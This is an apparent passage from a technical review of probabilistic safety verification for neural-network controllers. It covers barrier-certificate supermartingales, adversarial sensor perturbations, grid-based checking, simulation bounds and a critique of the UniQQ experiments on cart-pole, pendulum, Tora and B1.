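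Some versions of smoothing average the outputs for many noisy copies of a reading. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or right, the average of the two routes may lead straight into the obstacle. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) avoids this by grouping similar outputs and treating each group separately.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies a score that penalises variable rewards, because a controller with a good average can still occasionally fail disastrously. Controllers trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than ordinary ones, especially with large attack budgets, but too much caution lowered the scores again. The bounds are calculated from simulated runs, so they hold with 99 percent confidence rather than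 certainty. They also depend on the assumption that the attacker alters only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for their own certificate, whereas Li and colleagues assume it to make the calculation manageable.

### A game between attacker and chance

These certificates give a probability because of the controller's added noise. If nothing in the loop is random, an attacker either can or cannot drive the system from a given state into the unsafe set. The lowest safety probability the attacker can force is then 0 or 1, so a yes-or-no verdict contains the same information.

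This changes when a random draught w acts on the plant while the attacker chooses δ. One can then ask for the lowest probability of staying safe over all attackers within the budget. This is a game in which the attacker makes one kind of move and chance makes the other. For a finite horizon, one can solve it backwards. Let V₀(s) be 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. For safe states,

V_{t+1}(s) = inf over δ of E_w[V_t(f(s, π(s + δ), w))]

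and V_{t+1} is 0 for unsafe states. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that the attacker can reach or come arbitrarily close to. V_T(s) is then the lowest probability of staying safe for T steps.

A certificate can give a lower bound without this recursion. Let B be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in the unsafe set. For random disturbances alone, B certifies a probability if its expected next value never exceeds its present value. To include an attacker, one requires for every safe state s that

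E_w[sup over δ of B(f(s, π(s + δ), w))] ≤ B(s)

where the supremum, sup, is the highest value that the attacker can reach or approach. The probability of staying safe forever from s₀ is then at least 1 − B(s₀).

The condition covers adaptive attackers because it allows for every δ within the budget in every state. An attacker may choose δ using all past readings, a plan made in advance or a neural network, but δ must stay within the budget. The resulting value of B cannot exceed the supremum, so its expected next value is at most the current one. B is therefore a supermartingale against every such attacker, and there is no need to list their strategies.

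With the supremum inside the expectation, the attacker may even know the present draught before choosing the error. If the attacker has to choose first, a weaker condition is enough, with the supremum outside:

sup over δ of E_w[B(f(s, π(s + δ), w))] ≤ B(s)

Zhang and colleagues' equation for the lowest reward uses this second order. The order can make a large difference. Suppose the pole is upright, the draught is 0.4 to the left or right with equal probability, and the attacker's budget is 0.4, which moves the pole by 0.6. An attacker who knows the draught's direction pushes the same way and brings the pole down at once, while one who has to guess succeeds half the time.

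The earlier pole with the weak motor shows a guarantee of this kind that a verdict cannot express. With draughts of up to 0.2 and correct readings, it recovers from a tilt of 0.65 with probability 67/72. Now let an attacker shift each reading by up to 0.05:

- At any tilt above 0.55, the false reading is still above 0.5, so the motor pushes with full force whatever the attacker does.
- At a tilt of 0.55 or less, the next tilt is at most 0.275 + 0.075 + 0.2 = 0.55, so a pole that has recovered stays safe.

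The attacker therefore cannot lower the probability of staying safe forever from a starting tilt of 0.65, and the minimum over all attackers is still 67/72, or about 93 percent. The certificate B is the probability of falling from each tilt, which is 0 up to 0.55, 5/72 at 0.65, and 1 from 0.95 up. The correct verdict for a starting tilt of 0.65 is "unsafe" with or without the attacker. With any budget above 0.05, the attacker and an unlucky series of draughts can drive the pole out of the safe interval, and the lowest probability of staying safe forever is zero.

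### An attacker who gets through only sometimes

Chance can also affect the attack. Suppose the attacker again has a budget of 0.34 and there is no draught, but each false reading reaches the controller only with probability q, and otherwise the controller receives the correct reading.

From upright, six successes in a row bring the pole down. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps until the first run of n successes. After a run of n − 1, the next step either completes the run or sends the count back to zero, which gives

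Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/q, with E₀ = 0

For q = 0.5, the values are 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. The pole can fall slightly sooner, because two successes, then a miss, then five more successes also take it just past 1. Accounting for this gives the following averages.

| Chance of getting through, q | Steps until six successes in a row | Time until the pole falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.5 | 126 | 10 seconds |
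| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 28 hours |
| 0.01 | 1 trillion | 3,200 years |

At q = 0.1, the pole has about a 3.5 percent chance of falling within an hour. The correct verdict is "unsafe" for every q above zero, so a probability is as useful here as it was for draughts. An engineer could use the probability to decide whether an authentication check that stops 90 percent of false readings is good enough.

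That calculation assumes that the attacker makes a new, independent attempt at each step. If one success lets the attacker keep sending false readings, the average time to a fall at q = 0.1 is 15 steps instead of about a million. Intruders usually keep their access to a computer until someone notices, so 15 steps is often the more realistic figure.

### What becomes of the original claim

Zhi and colleagues cite attacks as a reason to compute probabilities, but model an attack like any other noise, as independent draws from the fixed distribution μ. Their certificate for a lower bound requires only that B not increase on average over μ. An attacker who picks the worst error at each step can make B increase every time.

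The lower bounds on the safety probability do not cover an adaptive attacker. For the pole with uniform errors of up to 0.34, a correct lower bound for an hour can be above 99.98 percent, yet an attacker with the same range of errors can cause a failure in 0.6 seconds. The upper bounds still hold for the worst attacker, who could draw errors from the noise distribution μ and so can make the safety probability at least as low as it is under noise.

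Their qualitative certificate, by contrast, must hold for every error that μ can produce, so a proof of almost-sure safety also protects against any attacker restricted to those errors. Of the two methods, only the one the paper calls inadequate gives a valid guarantee against attacks. Replacing the average over μ with a supremum would fix the quantitative method, but without a draught in the model, the worst-case probability from each state would be 0 or 1.

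The model could still describe an attacker who disturbs the readings without seeing the plant, such as someone operating a radio jammer, provided the resulting errors are independent. Such an attacker is much weaker than the ones in the experiments above.

There is a good case for using worst-case verdicts for attacks. The probability of an attack is hard to estimate from past records, because attackers change their methods when a defence works. A failure that noise would very rarely cause may also be the first one an attacker tries to cause. The FAA's definition of external events, which excludes sabotage, fits this view.

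The opposing argument is that a worst-case verdict is only as good as its budget, the largest error an attacker is assumed to be able to introduce. The verifier shows that the pole is safe against shifts of up to a third and unsafe against anything larger, but what an attacker can do doesn't depend on the pole. Someone who controls the connection between sensor and controller can send any number, so the budget is the largest error that the software's plausibility checks miss, which may depend on the attacker's skill. If an engineer judges that there is a 90 percent chance the budget is at most a third, the proof supports a safety probability of at least 90 percent.

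## How a probability of safety is computed

Suppose again that the disturbances are random with a known distribution. The engineer can then calculate the probability of staying safe by working backwards from the horizon, as in the game between attacker and chance but without the attacker. This is easy for the pole, which has one state variable. For a plant with a dozen state variables, even a coarse grid with 100 values per variable would have 10²⁴ points. Verifiers therefore often look for a certificate instead, which is a function B of the state whose properties they can check one step at a time.

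### Certificates that do not rise on average

The idea comes from gambling. Someone who starts with 10 pence, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot borrow has at most a 10 percent chance of ever owning a pound. A higher chance would raise the gambler's expected wealth above 10 pence, which such games cannot do. The gambler's wealth is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939.

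The earlier certificate against attackers rests on the same inequality. For random disturbances alone, B needs three properties:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s;
2. B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s;
3. E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) for every safe state s, where s′ is the next state and E averages over the disturbance.

The probability of ever entering the unsafe set from s₀ is then at most B(s₀). The proof is short:

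1. Stop every run when it first enters the unsafe set, and keep B at the value it has there.
2. By the third property, the expected value of B after T steps is at most B(s₀).
3. In that average, each run that has failed counts for at least 1, and every other run counts for at least 0. The probability of having failed within T steps is therefore at most B(s₀).
4. This limit is the same for every T, so it also holds for an infinite horizon.

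Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas developed both such certificates and the kind that proves safety against every disturbance in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). The mathematics is older, and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) credits Harold Kushner with bounds of this type from 1966 and 1967.

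The certificate B for the pole with the weak motor can be checked by hand. With draughts of up to 0.2 and correct readings, this pole always recovers from tilts of up to 0.55. B is 0 up to that tilt, rises linearly to 1 at a tilt of 0.75, and stays at 1 beyond it. From a tilt of 0.65, where B is 0.5, the next tilt is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.75. B is 0 over the lower half of that range and rises from 0 to 1 over the upper half, so its average is 0.25, which is less than 0.5. The other tilts pass the same check.

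This proves that the pole recovers from a tilt of 0.65 with a probability of at least 50 percent. The true probability is 93 percent. If B rises more gently and reaches 1 only at a tilt of 0.85, it still meets the conditions, and the guaranteed probability rises to 67 percent. With an even gentler slope, B fails the third condition.

A certificate's value in any state is an upper bound on the true probability of failure from that state. The true probability is itself a certificate, because its current value is the average of its possible next values. It is therefore the best certificate, but the engineer cannot calculate it and so searches for a certificate slightly above it.

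### Letting the certificate rise a little

The pole in a draught of up to 0.51 is certain to fall eventually, so every certificate of this kind has a value of at least 1 when the pole is upright. To get an informative bound, one has to fix a horizon and relax the third condition to

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) + c

for some constant c. The expected value of B then rises by at most c per step, and the same proof gives

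probability of failure within T steps ≤ B(s₀) + cT

Specialists call such a B a c-martingale. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method to Kushner (1967) and to Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012). *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) applies it to systems where a neural network represents the plant as well as the controller.

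For the pole, a natural first choice is B(x) = x², which is 0 when the pole is upright and 1 at the point of no return. A draught that is uniformly distributed between −0.51 and 0.51 has a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.51²/3, or 0.0867. The expected next value is therefore

E[(0.5x + w)²] = 0.25x² + 0.0867

The rise is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.0867. The bound on the probability of a fall is 95 percent after 11 steps and exceeds 100 percent from step 12 on. The proof is correct, but it gives no guarantee beyond 1.1 seconds, even though the pole will probably stand for months.

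The certificate x² rises too early. At a harmless tilt of 0.5, it has already reached a quarter of its final value. A better certificate stays close to zero until the tilt becomes dangerous. One candidate is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(z) = (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)/2, which grows exponentially on both sides of zero. For B(x) = cosh(10x)/cosh(10), the expected next value is 16.08 cosh(5x)/cosh(10), and the largest expected rise is 0.003.

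| Certificate B(x) | Largest rise per step, c | How long the bound stays below 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0867 | 1.1 seconds |
| x⁴ | 0.018 | 5.5 seconds |
| cosh(10x)/cosh(10) | 0.003 | 33 seconds |
| cosh(100x)/cosh(100) | 0.00018 | 9 minutes |
| probability of falling within the next five steps | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 months |

The factor of 100 is about the best choice for the hyperbolic cosine. The last row uses the earlier finding about how the pole falls. Its B is the probability that the pole falls within five steps from its present tilt. The expected value of B one step later is the probability of falling within six steps, so the expected rise is the probability that the first fall comes at exactly the sixth step. From any safe tilt, this is at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ because, as before, it takes six strong draughts in the same direction. An upright pole cannot fall within five steps,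 so B(0) = 0, and the bound for an hour is again 0.019 percent.

All five functions are valid certificates for the same pole. The true risk per step is below 10⁻⁸, so the bound from x² is more than eight million times the true risk, and the bound from cosh(10x)/cosh(10) is about 300,000 times the true risk. An engineer who wanted a guarantee for an hour and had only one of these two bounds would know no more than if a qualitative verifier had returned "Unknown".

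Many researchers restrict B to polynomials, for which there are efficient solvers. The solver writes B as a sum of squares, so that it cannot be negative, and searches for the coefficients that give the best bound. Mazouz and colleagues show that the degree must be at least 2, because a non-constant linear function is negative somewhere, and a constant has to be at least 1 everywhere, which makes the bound useless.

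The term cT also adds up the risk wastefully, because it ignores the fact that B falls when it is large. For x², the expected next value is only a quarter of the present value, plus 0.0867. In general, suppose

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s)/α + β

for some α above 1, and β is at most 1 − 1/α. Then 1 − B shrinks on average by at most a factor of 1 − β per step, which gives

probability of staying safe for T steps ≥ (1 − B(s₀)) · (1 − β)ᵀ

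This lower bound decreases exponentially and never reaches zero if B(s₀) is below 1. For x², it is 0.913ᵀ, which is 34 percent at step 12 and 1 percent at step 50. The linear bound was already useless at step 12. With the best hyperbolic cosine, the bound for a full hour is 0.17 percent, while the true probability is above 99.98 percent. The better formula helps, but much less than a better B would. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) also lets the permitted rise depend on the state. Its bounds are never worse than those with a constant c, and are often better when the noise is strong.

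These certificates need B to be defined at every state the plant can reach, because otherwise its average over next states is undefined. Zhi and colleagues assume that the plant stays inside a closed and bounded region. For the pole at r = 0.51, the interval from −1.02 to 1.02 is such a region, but Gaussian draughts can push the pole out of any bounded interval. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that many systems have no suitable region, and that the guarantees fail if one is merely assumed to exist. The remedy is either to require B to be large enough everywhere outside the region, or to define B on all states reachable in one step from the safe set and stop a run as soon as it leaves the safe set.

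### Proving that a system is not safe enough

An upper bound on the probability of safety comes from reversing the inequality. Let B lie between 0 and 1 everywhere, and suppose that for every safe state

B(s) ≤ γE[B(s′)]

for some γ slightly below 1. The probability of eventual failure is then at least B(s₀). To see why, apply the condition T times. B(s₀) can be no larger than the probability of having failed within T steps plus γᵀ, and γᵀ shrinks to nothing as T grows.

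Without the factor γ, a B with the constant value 0.6 would pass for every system, wrongly implying a 60 percent risk of failure even for a machine that never fails. For the machine with a one in a thousand chance of failing at each step, one can set γ = 0.9999 and let B be 0.909 while the machine is safe and 1 once it has failed. This proves that the machine has at most a 9.1 percent probability of staying safe for ever. Moving γ closer to 1 brings this bound closer to the true value, zero.

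Over a finite horizon, one can use a steady drift towards danger. Suppose a current carries a boat towards a rock 10 metres away, and at each step the distance changes by a random amount between −2 metres and +1 metre, with every value equally likely. On average the boat gets half a metre closer. In general, let B be non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, let it fall by at least ε per step on average, and let each change lie in a range of width R. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random changes can stray from its average, then gives

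probability of staying safe for T steps ≤ exp(−2(εT − B(s₀))² / (TR²))

once εT is larger than B(s₀). For the boat, B is the distance, ε is 0.5 and R is 3, so the probability of missing the rock for 100 steps is at most 2.9 percent. The true probability is less than 2 in a million. Upper bounds can therefore be as loose as lower ones, although 2.9 percent would be enough to reject this boat.

Zhi and colleagues give bounds of all these kinds, but three of their formulas cannot be right as the technical report prints them.

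- The upper bound for an infinite horizon also requires B to be smaller in the unsafe set than at the start. No function can satisfy this, because the condition with γ forces the largest values of B into the unsafe set. Dropping the extra requirement repairs the bound.
- The linear upper bound for T steps becomes negative when T is large, even for systems that still have a positive probability of being safe.
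- The exponential lower bound can increase with T. Take a system that starts at B = 0.5 and has a one in four chance of moving to an unsafe state with B = 1, and otherwise rests for ever at B = 0. It satisfies the conditions with α = 2 and β = 0. The formula then guarantees safety for two steps with a probability of 87.5 percent, but the true value is 75 percent.

These problems do not affect the bounds for a B that never rises on average, for a rise of at most c per step, or for a steady drift. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* has since proposed further upper bounds for finite horizons, and describes Zhi and colleagues' assumptions about the plant's region as strong.

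A similar pair of inequalities bounds a controller's average reward. In their 2023 work on reward martingales, Zhi and colleagues look for a function h that is never smaller than the reward of the next step plus the expected next value of h. If the run is sure to end and h changes by a limited amount per step, the expected total reward is at most h(s₀) minus the smallest value h can take at the end. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound. They also bound the probability that the total reward falls far outside this range. These bounds describe performance, which can stay high while safety violations become common, as in the driving simulator under attack.

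### Training and checking a neural certificate

For a plant with a neural network controller, Zhi and colleagues train a second network to serve as B, using the same cycle of training and checking as for a qualitative certificate. The new difficulty is computing the expected value E[B(s′)]. During training, they estimate it at each sample state by sampling disturbances, computing the next state for each, and averaging B over those next states.

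As before, the training program penalises violations of the conditions. A network could avoid all these penalties by returning 1 everywhere, which is a valid certificate for every system but guarantees nothing. Zhi and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on simulation. They run the controller many times from each sampled initial state, record how often it stays safe, and penalise B if its guarantee, 1 − B, is lower than that frequency. Misleading simulations may make the certificate loose or cause it to fail its check, but a certificate that passes is still valid because the simulations only guide the training.

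The check must cover all states, of which there are infinitely many. Zhi and colleagues lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point they require B to fall on average by at least a margin

ζ = τ · L_B · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π))

where L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the controller, meaning the largest factor by which each can magnify a small change in its input. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes B(s) by at most τL_B. It changes the action by at most τL_π and the next state by at most τL_f(1 + L_π), so it changes the next value of B by at most L_B times that. The margin ζ is the sum of both changes. If B falls by at least this much on average at the grid point, it cannot rise on average anywhere nearby.

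For the pole, L_π is 1.5 and L_f is 2, so the margin is 6τL_B. A margin of 1.5τL_B would be enough, because the controller's push cancels most of the plant's doubling. Multiplying the constants leaves out this cancellation, as adding separate intervals did in reachability analysis.

If a certificate may rise by c per step, the margin adds to c. Keeping the margin no larger than c takes about 140 grid points for the certificate x², whose slope is at most 2 between upright and the point of no return. For cosh(100x)/cosh(100), the slope reaches 100 and c is very small, so the check needs about 3.4 million points. With the same spacing in four state variables, the two checks would need 384 million and 10²⁶ points. The best certificate in the table is even harder to check. It jumps from about 0.01 to 1 at the point of no return, and a neural network, which is continuous, can only approximate the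 jump with an extremely steep slope. Tighter guarantees thus tend to require steeper certificates, which need more grid points to check.

At each grid point, the checker must also bound the average of B over the disturbance, because there is no formula for the average output of a neural network. It divides the range of disturbances into cells, finds an upper limit for B in each cell by interval arithmetic, and averages these limits, weighted by each cell's probability. For the certificate x² and an upright pole, the true average is 0.0867. With 4 equal cells the bound is 0.163, with 8 cells it is 0.122, and with 100 cells it is 0.089. If several disturbances act at once, the number of cells multiplies, just as the number of grid points does.

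Training can also fail to find a certificate that exists. Cao and colleagues compared neural certificates with polynomial ones on a model of two interacting species that had to reach a target region without leaving a larger one. A polynomial of degree 10 proved a probability of at least 85 percent in about 3 seconds, and one of degree 12 proved at least 90 percent in about 6 seconds. Training produced no valid neural certificate, but the networks were small and training was limited to ten rounds, so a longer attempt might have succeeded. The polynomial solver requires the system's equations to be polynomials, and they no longer are when they include a typical neural network controller. Mazouz and colleagues get around this by replacing the network with linear bounds in each of many small regions.

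### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

High guarantees are particularly hard to check on a grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, explain why and offer a remedy. They work with reach-avoid requirements, which say that the system must reach a set of goal states without entering the unsafe set first, with a probability of at least ρ. For this they use a function V with the following properties:

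1. V is never negative, and is at most 1 at every initial state;
2. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state;
3. V falls by at least some fixed amount on average at every step, as long as the system has not reached the goal and V is below 1/(1 − ρ).

V has to grow from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) before the system can enter the unsafe set. By the gambler's argument, the probability of this is at most 1 − ρ. The steady fall in V keeps the system from wandering forever, because a quantity that is never negative cannot keep falling by a fixed amount.

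For a guarantee of 99.9999 percent, V must grow from 1 on the initial states to a million on the unsafe set. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, as they are for the pole, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least 999,999. The margin at every grid point is proportional to this constant, even where V is close to 1, so the whole grid would have to be fine enough for the steepest part of V.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm has to grow only from 0 to log(1,000,000), so the smallest possible Lipschitz constant falls from about a million to 13.8. For a guarantee of 99.9999999 percent, it would fall from about a billion to 20.7. If U is the logarithm, the third condition becomes

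log E[exp(U(s′))] ≤ U(s) − ε

for some ε above zero. This is the old condition for V = exp(U) in another form, with a slightly different requirement on how much V must fall.

The logarithmic scale helps mainly by making the margin small where V is small, since subtracting a margin from U means multiplying V by a factor slightly below 1. Badings and colleagues give an example with ρ = 99.99 percent and a grid point where V is about 148. The ordinary method would require the expected next value of V to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is never negative. The new condition requires it to be below 145.5. The ordinary method would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension to allow the same value.

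Badings and colleagues also calculate smaller Lipschitz constants for the networks. The usual method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which assumes that the worst cases in all the layers coincide. Their method weights each neuron by how much it can affect later layers. It also splits each ReLU unit into a linear part and an absolute value, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, because effects can cancel in the linear part. In a small example with two layers of connections, the usual method gives a bound of 10 and theirs gives 4.

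When a condition fails at a grid point, Badings and colleagues' checker first checks whether a finer grid could help. If the function itself breaks the condition at that point, the checker returns the point to the training program as a counterexample. Otherwise, it refines the grid only there. With all these improvements, Badings and colleagues could verify guarantees of up to 99.9999 percent.

Their training program changes the controller as well as the certificate, so the proof may not apply to the controller the engineer started with. If that original controller is already in use or certified by a regulator, a proof about a different controller doesn't answer the engineer's question. The guarantee also allows one failure in every million runs. If a run lasts about an hour, that is far above the FAA's limit for catastrophic conditions.

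### Dividing the states into cells

One can also replace the continuous system with a finite one instead of searching for a certificate. For the pole, one might divide the tilts between −1 and 1 into cells of width 0.1 and add one more state for a fallen pole. The probability that the next tilt lies between 0.7 and 0.8 is 1.0 percent from a tilt of 0.4 and 5.9 percent from a tilt of 0.5, so one records the interval from 1.0 to 5.9 percent for the cell from 0.4 to 0.5. Doing this for every pair of cells gives an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within limits.

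A program then computes the probability of staying safe twice, once with the least favourable values in all the intervals and once with the most favourable. The true probability lies between the two results. Păsăreanu and colleagues also obtained a finite model for the taxiing aircraft, but they used error rates estimated from images. The intervals here follow from the plant's equations and enclose the true values.

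This works very well for the pole. With 2,000 cells of width 0.001, the worst case puts the pole at the outer edge of its cell at every step, which has the same effect as raising every possible tilt by at most 0.001. Repeating the earlier calculation with this change gives a risk of at most 0.025 percent for an hour, compared with 0.019 percent before. The formulas with x² or a hyperbolic cosine all give much looser bounds.

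The method becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Four variables with 2,000 cells each would give 1.6 × 10¹³ cells. Abate (2025) considers this growth the main weakness of finite models in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. He reports that current algorithms either build a compact model slowly or a large one quickly. Certificates avoid building the model but require finding a suitable function. Zhi and colleagues mention an earlier method for neural network controllers that took up to 50 minutes to verify 7 steps.

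Cells can also give bounds on the probability that a single use of the network is safe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the inputs into boxes and prove that as many boxes as possible give only safe outputs or only unsafe ones. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method then keeps splitting the undecided box with the highest probability. To use this for a closed loop, one would have to treat the disturbance at each step as a separate input. The pyramid of dangerous draughts in the earlier calculation was a set of values for six such inputs, one for each step of the pole. An hour of control would have 36,000 inputs.

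### Simulating many runs

The simplest way to estimate a probability of failure is to simulate the system and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 5 percent whenever p is larger than about 3/N. So if none of the N runs fails, p is at most 3/N with 95 percent confidence.

If the pole at r = 0.51 didn't fall in 10,000 simulated hours, the risk of a fall per hour would be at most 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A computer can simulate these 360 million steps quickly. The bound would be nearly as good as the one from the pyramid, and computing it requires no knowledge of how the pole falls. The number of runs needed also doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. For a system that fails often, about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability of failure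 to within one percentage point, with the same confidence.

Simulation has other limits.

- To show that a risk is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, one would have to simulate about 3 billion hours without a single failure, or 10¹⁴ steps for the pole.
- The result applies to one starting state, or to starting states drawn at random from a stated distribution. A certificate covers every state for which it has a value below 1.
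- No run is infinitely long, so simulation alone proves nothing about an infinite horizon.
- The confidence level allows for bad luck in the sample. An engineer who tests 100 controllers in this way and keeps those without failures should expect some of them to be worse than the bound.

Whether a proof is worth the extra effort therefore depends on how small the risk has to be. If a failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable, a few thousand simulated runs give a useful answer for almost any controller, while a valid certificate may give a worse answer or be impossible to find. Plain simulation is too slow for a rate of one in a billion. A certificate can in principle still bound the risk, but its value at the start must then be extremely close to zero, where it is hardest to check.

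A certificate depends on the same model as the simulation, so both results are wrong if the draughts are stronger or last longer than the assumed distribution allows.

### A threshold is a yes-or-no question too

Mazouz and colleagues define the verifier's task as proving that the probability of staying safe is at least a given threshold. Badings and colleagues do the same with a threshold ρ, and Cao and colleagues describe quantitative verification in general as checking whether the probability of success exceeds a threshold. Such a check returns "yes" or "not proven". One could object that this just replaces one yes-or-no verdict with another, and that the complaint about qualitative verification was never really about the form of the answer.

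The objection is correct about the form. A threshold check can also end in "unknown", for the same reasons. A verifier using x² as its certificate could not even prove that the pole at r = 0.51 has a 10 percent chance of standing for two minutes.

The verdict is now about a different property. At r = 0.51, the correct qualitative verdict is "unsafe" for both the pole's original controller and the gentler one. But the original controller keeps the pole standing for an hour with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, and the gentler one does not. Almost-sure safety is the special case in which the probability threshold is 1.

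Choosing a threshold is also closer to how people make the final decision. A regulator must approve or reject a machine, and the FAA's failure rates are limits that a design either stays within or exceeds. In qualitative verification, the property being checked fixes the limit at zero risk, while a threshold can be set by the people responsible for the machine.

A method that bounds the probability of safety gives more information than a check against a single threshold, because one result can settle many thresholds. A lower bound of 0.95 and an upper bound of 0.97 settle every threshold except those in between, while bounds of 0 and 1 settle none.

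## What happened when both methods were run on the same controllers

Only experiments can show how close such bounds are to each other in practice. Zhi and colleagues implemented their procedure in a prototype called UniQQ and ran both kinds of verification on four neural network controllers, with increasing errors in the observed state.

| System | Task | State variables | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
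| Cart-pole | keep a pole upright by pushing its cart left or right | 4 | 3 of 200 neurons |
| Pendulum | swing up from a random position and stay upright | 3 | 2 of 200 neurons |
| Tora | steady a cart on a spring by turning an arm inside it | 4 | 2 of 200 neurons |
| B1 | keep a small nonlinear system out of dangerous areas | 2 | 2 of 100 neurons |

At every step, each observed variable gets its own random error, uniformly distributed between −r and r. The same radius r applies to every variable, whatever its unit, so one can't compare a radius of 0.03 for the cart-pole with one of 0.04 for Tora. Nothing disturbs the plant, and no sensor fails.

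For each system and radius, UniQQ runs in up to three stages. It searches first for a proof of almost-sure safety, then for bounds over an infinite horizon, and then for bounds over T steps. Every search has a time limit. If a search in the second or third stage runs out of time, the procedure stops, so quantitative verification can also end without an answer.

For comparison, Zhi and colleagues chose 10,000 initial states at random and simulated 10,000 episodes, or single runs, from each of them.

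### Seven proofs and five failures

The first stage gave these results.

| System | Radius r | Verdict | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0 | safe | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 0.01 | unknown, then safe with a 2-inductive certificate | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 0.03 | unknown | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | safe | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | unknown | 675 |
| Pendulum | 0.03 | unknown | 720 |
| Tora | 0 | safe | 0 |
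| Tora | 0.02 | unknown, then safe with a 2-inductive certificate | 0 |
| Tora | 0.04 | unknown | 1,113 |
| B1 | 0 | safe | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1 | safe | 0 |
| B1 | 0.2 | unknown | 43 |

Zhi and colleagues do not state the total number of episodes next to the failure counts, so it is hard to tell how serious the failures are. Read literally, their description of the simulations implies 100 million episodes per setting, but nothing in the paper confirms this. With that total, Tora at 0.04 would fail about once in 90,000 episodes, and B1 at 0.2 about once in 2.3 million. If the counts instead come from one episode per initial state, the total is 10,000, and the same two systems fail in 11 percent and 0.4 percent of episodes.

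On either reading, a failed episode answers the yes-or-no question, because an almost-surely safe system would never produce one, apart from rounding errors in the simulation. The five settings that stayed "unknown" are therefore "not safe". UniQQ reports them as unknown only because its qualitative stage, unlike the reachability tools CORA and α,β-CROWN, cannot turn a failed run into a verdict. Combining the certificates with the simulations gives a yes-or-no answer for all 12 settings, seven "safe" and five "unsafe".

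The quantitative stage was needed to show how many failures a correct "unsafe" verdict covers, not to settle any undecided case. B1 at 0.2 and Tora at 0.04 both received that verdict, but their failure counts differ by a factor of 26.

The pendulum's failure counts are odd. The controller is proven safe without errors, but errors of up to 0.01 cause 675 failures. Tripling that limit adds only 45 more, a difference that could be due to chance. A few starting positions may be so sensitive that any error decides whether the controller fails. Counts for each starting position would show whether this is true, but the paper gives only totals.

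### When a better proof was the remedy

The cart-pole at 0.01 and Tora at 0.02 are the most instructive cases for the argument against yes-or-no verification. Zhi and colleagues recommend going on to probabilities when the result is "unknown", but in both these cases 2-induction turned the "unknown" into a proof.

A probability would have been a weaker result than a proof of safety. Even if 100 million simulated episodes produced no failures, the risk per episode could still be as high as 3 in 100 million, at 95 percent confidence. A quantitative certificate could have given a lower bound on the probability of safety, but that bound would probably have been below 1. For the cart-pole, finding an ordinary lower bound took 2,319 seconds on average, compared with 1,059 seconds for a 2-inductive proof of safety. For Tora, the lower bound was faster to find, at 280 seconds compared with 416.

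An engineer who gets an "unknown" should therefore simulate the system first. If some runs fail, no proof of safety exists, and it makes sense to calculate how often they fail. If none fail, it may be worth trying a different kind of certificate, a longer search or a finer enclosure before calculating a failure rate.

### What the bounds enclose

In the second stage, the simulated frequency of safe episodes lay between the certified lower and upper bounds for all four systems. Zhi and colleagues present the bounds in graphs, without a table of values, and take this agreement as evidence that the certificates are effective. The agreement shows that the bounds do not contradict the simulations. The bounds' usefulness depends on how far apart they are, and Zhi and colleagues report only that this distance varies with the system and the noise.

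Bounds for an infinite horizon are also harder to compare with simulation, because every simulated episode has to end. For the pole in a draught of up to 0.51, almost every hour-long simulation would end with the pole upright, although the probability that it stands forever is zero. A correct upper bound on that probability could be close to zero, far below the simulated frequency. An upper bound that stays above the simulated frequency may therefore be loose.

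Each curve shows an average over the 10,000 initial states, but Zhi and colleagues define a lower bound as one that holds from every initial state. An average can hide a very bad initial state. For example, the pole with the weak motor recovers with certainty from a tilt of 0.55, with probability 67/72 from 0.65, and with probability 5/72 from 0.85. These probabilities average two thirds, although the lowest is 7 percent.

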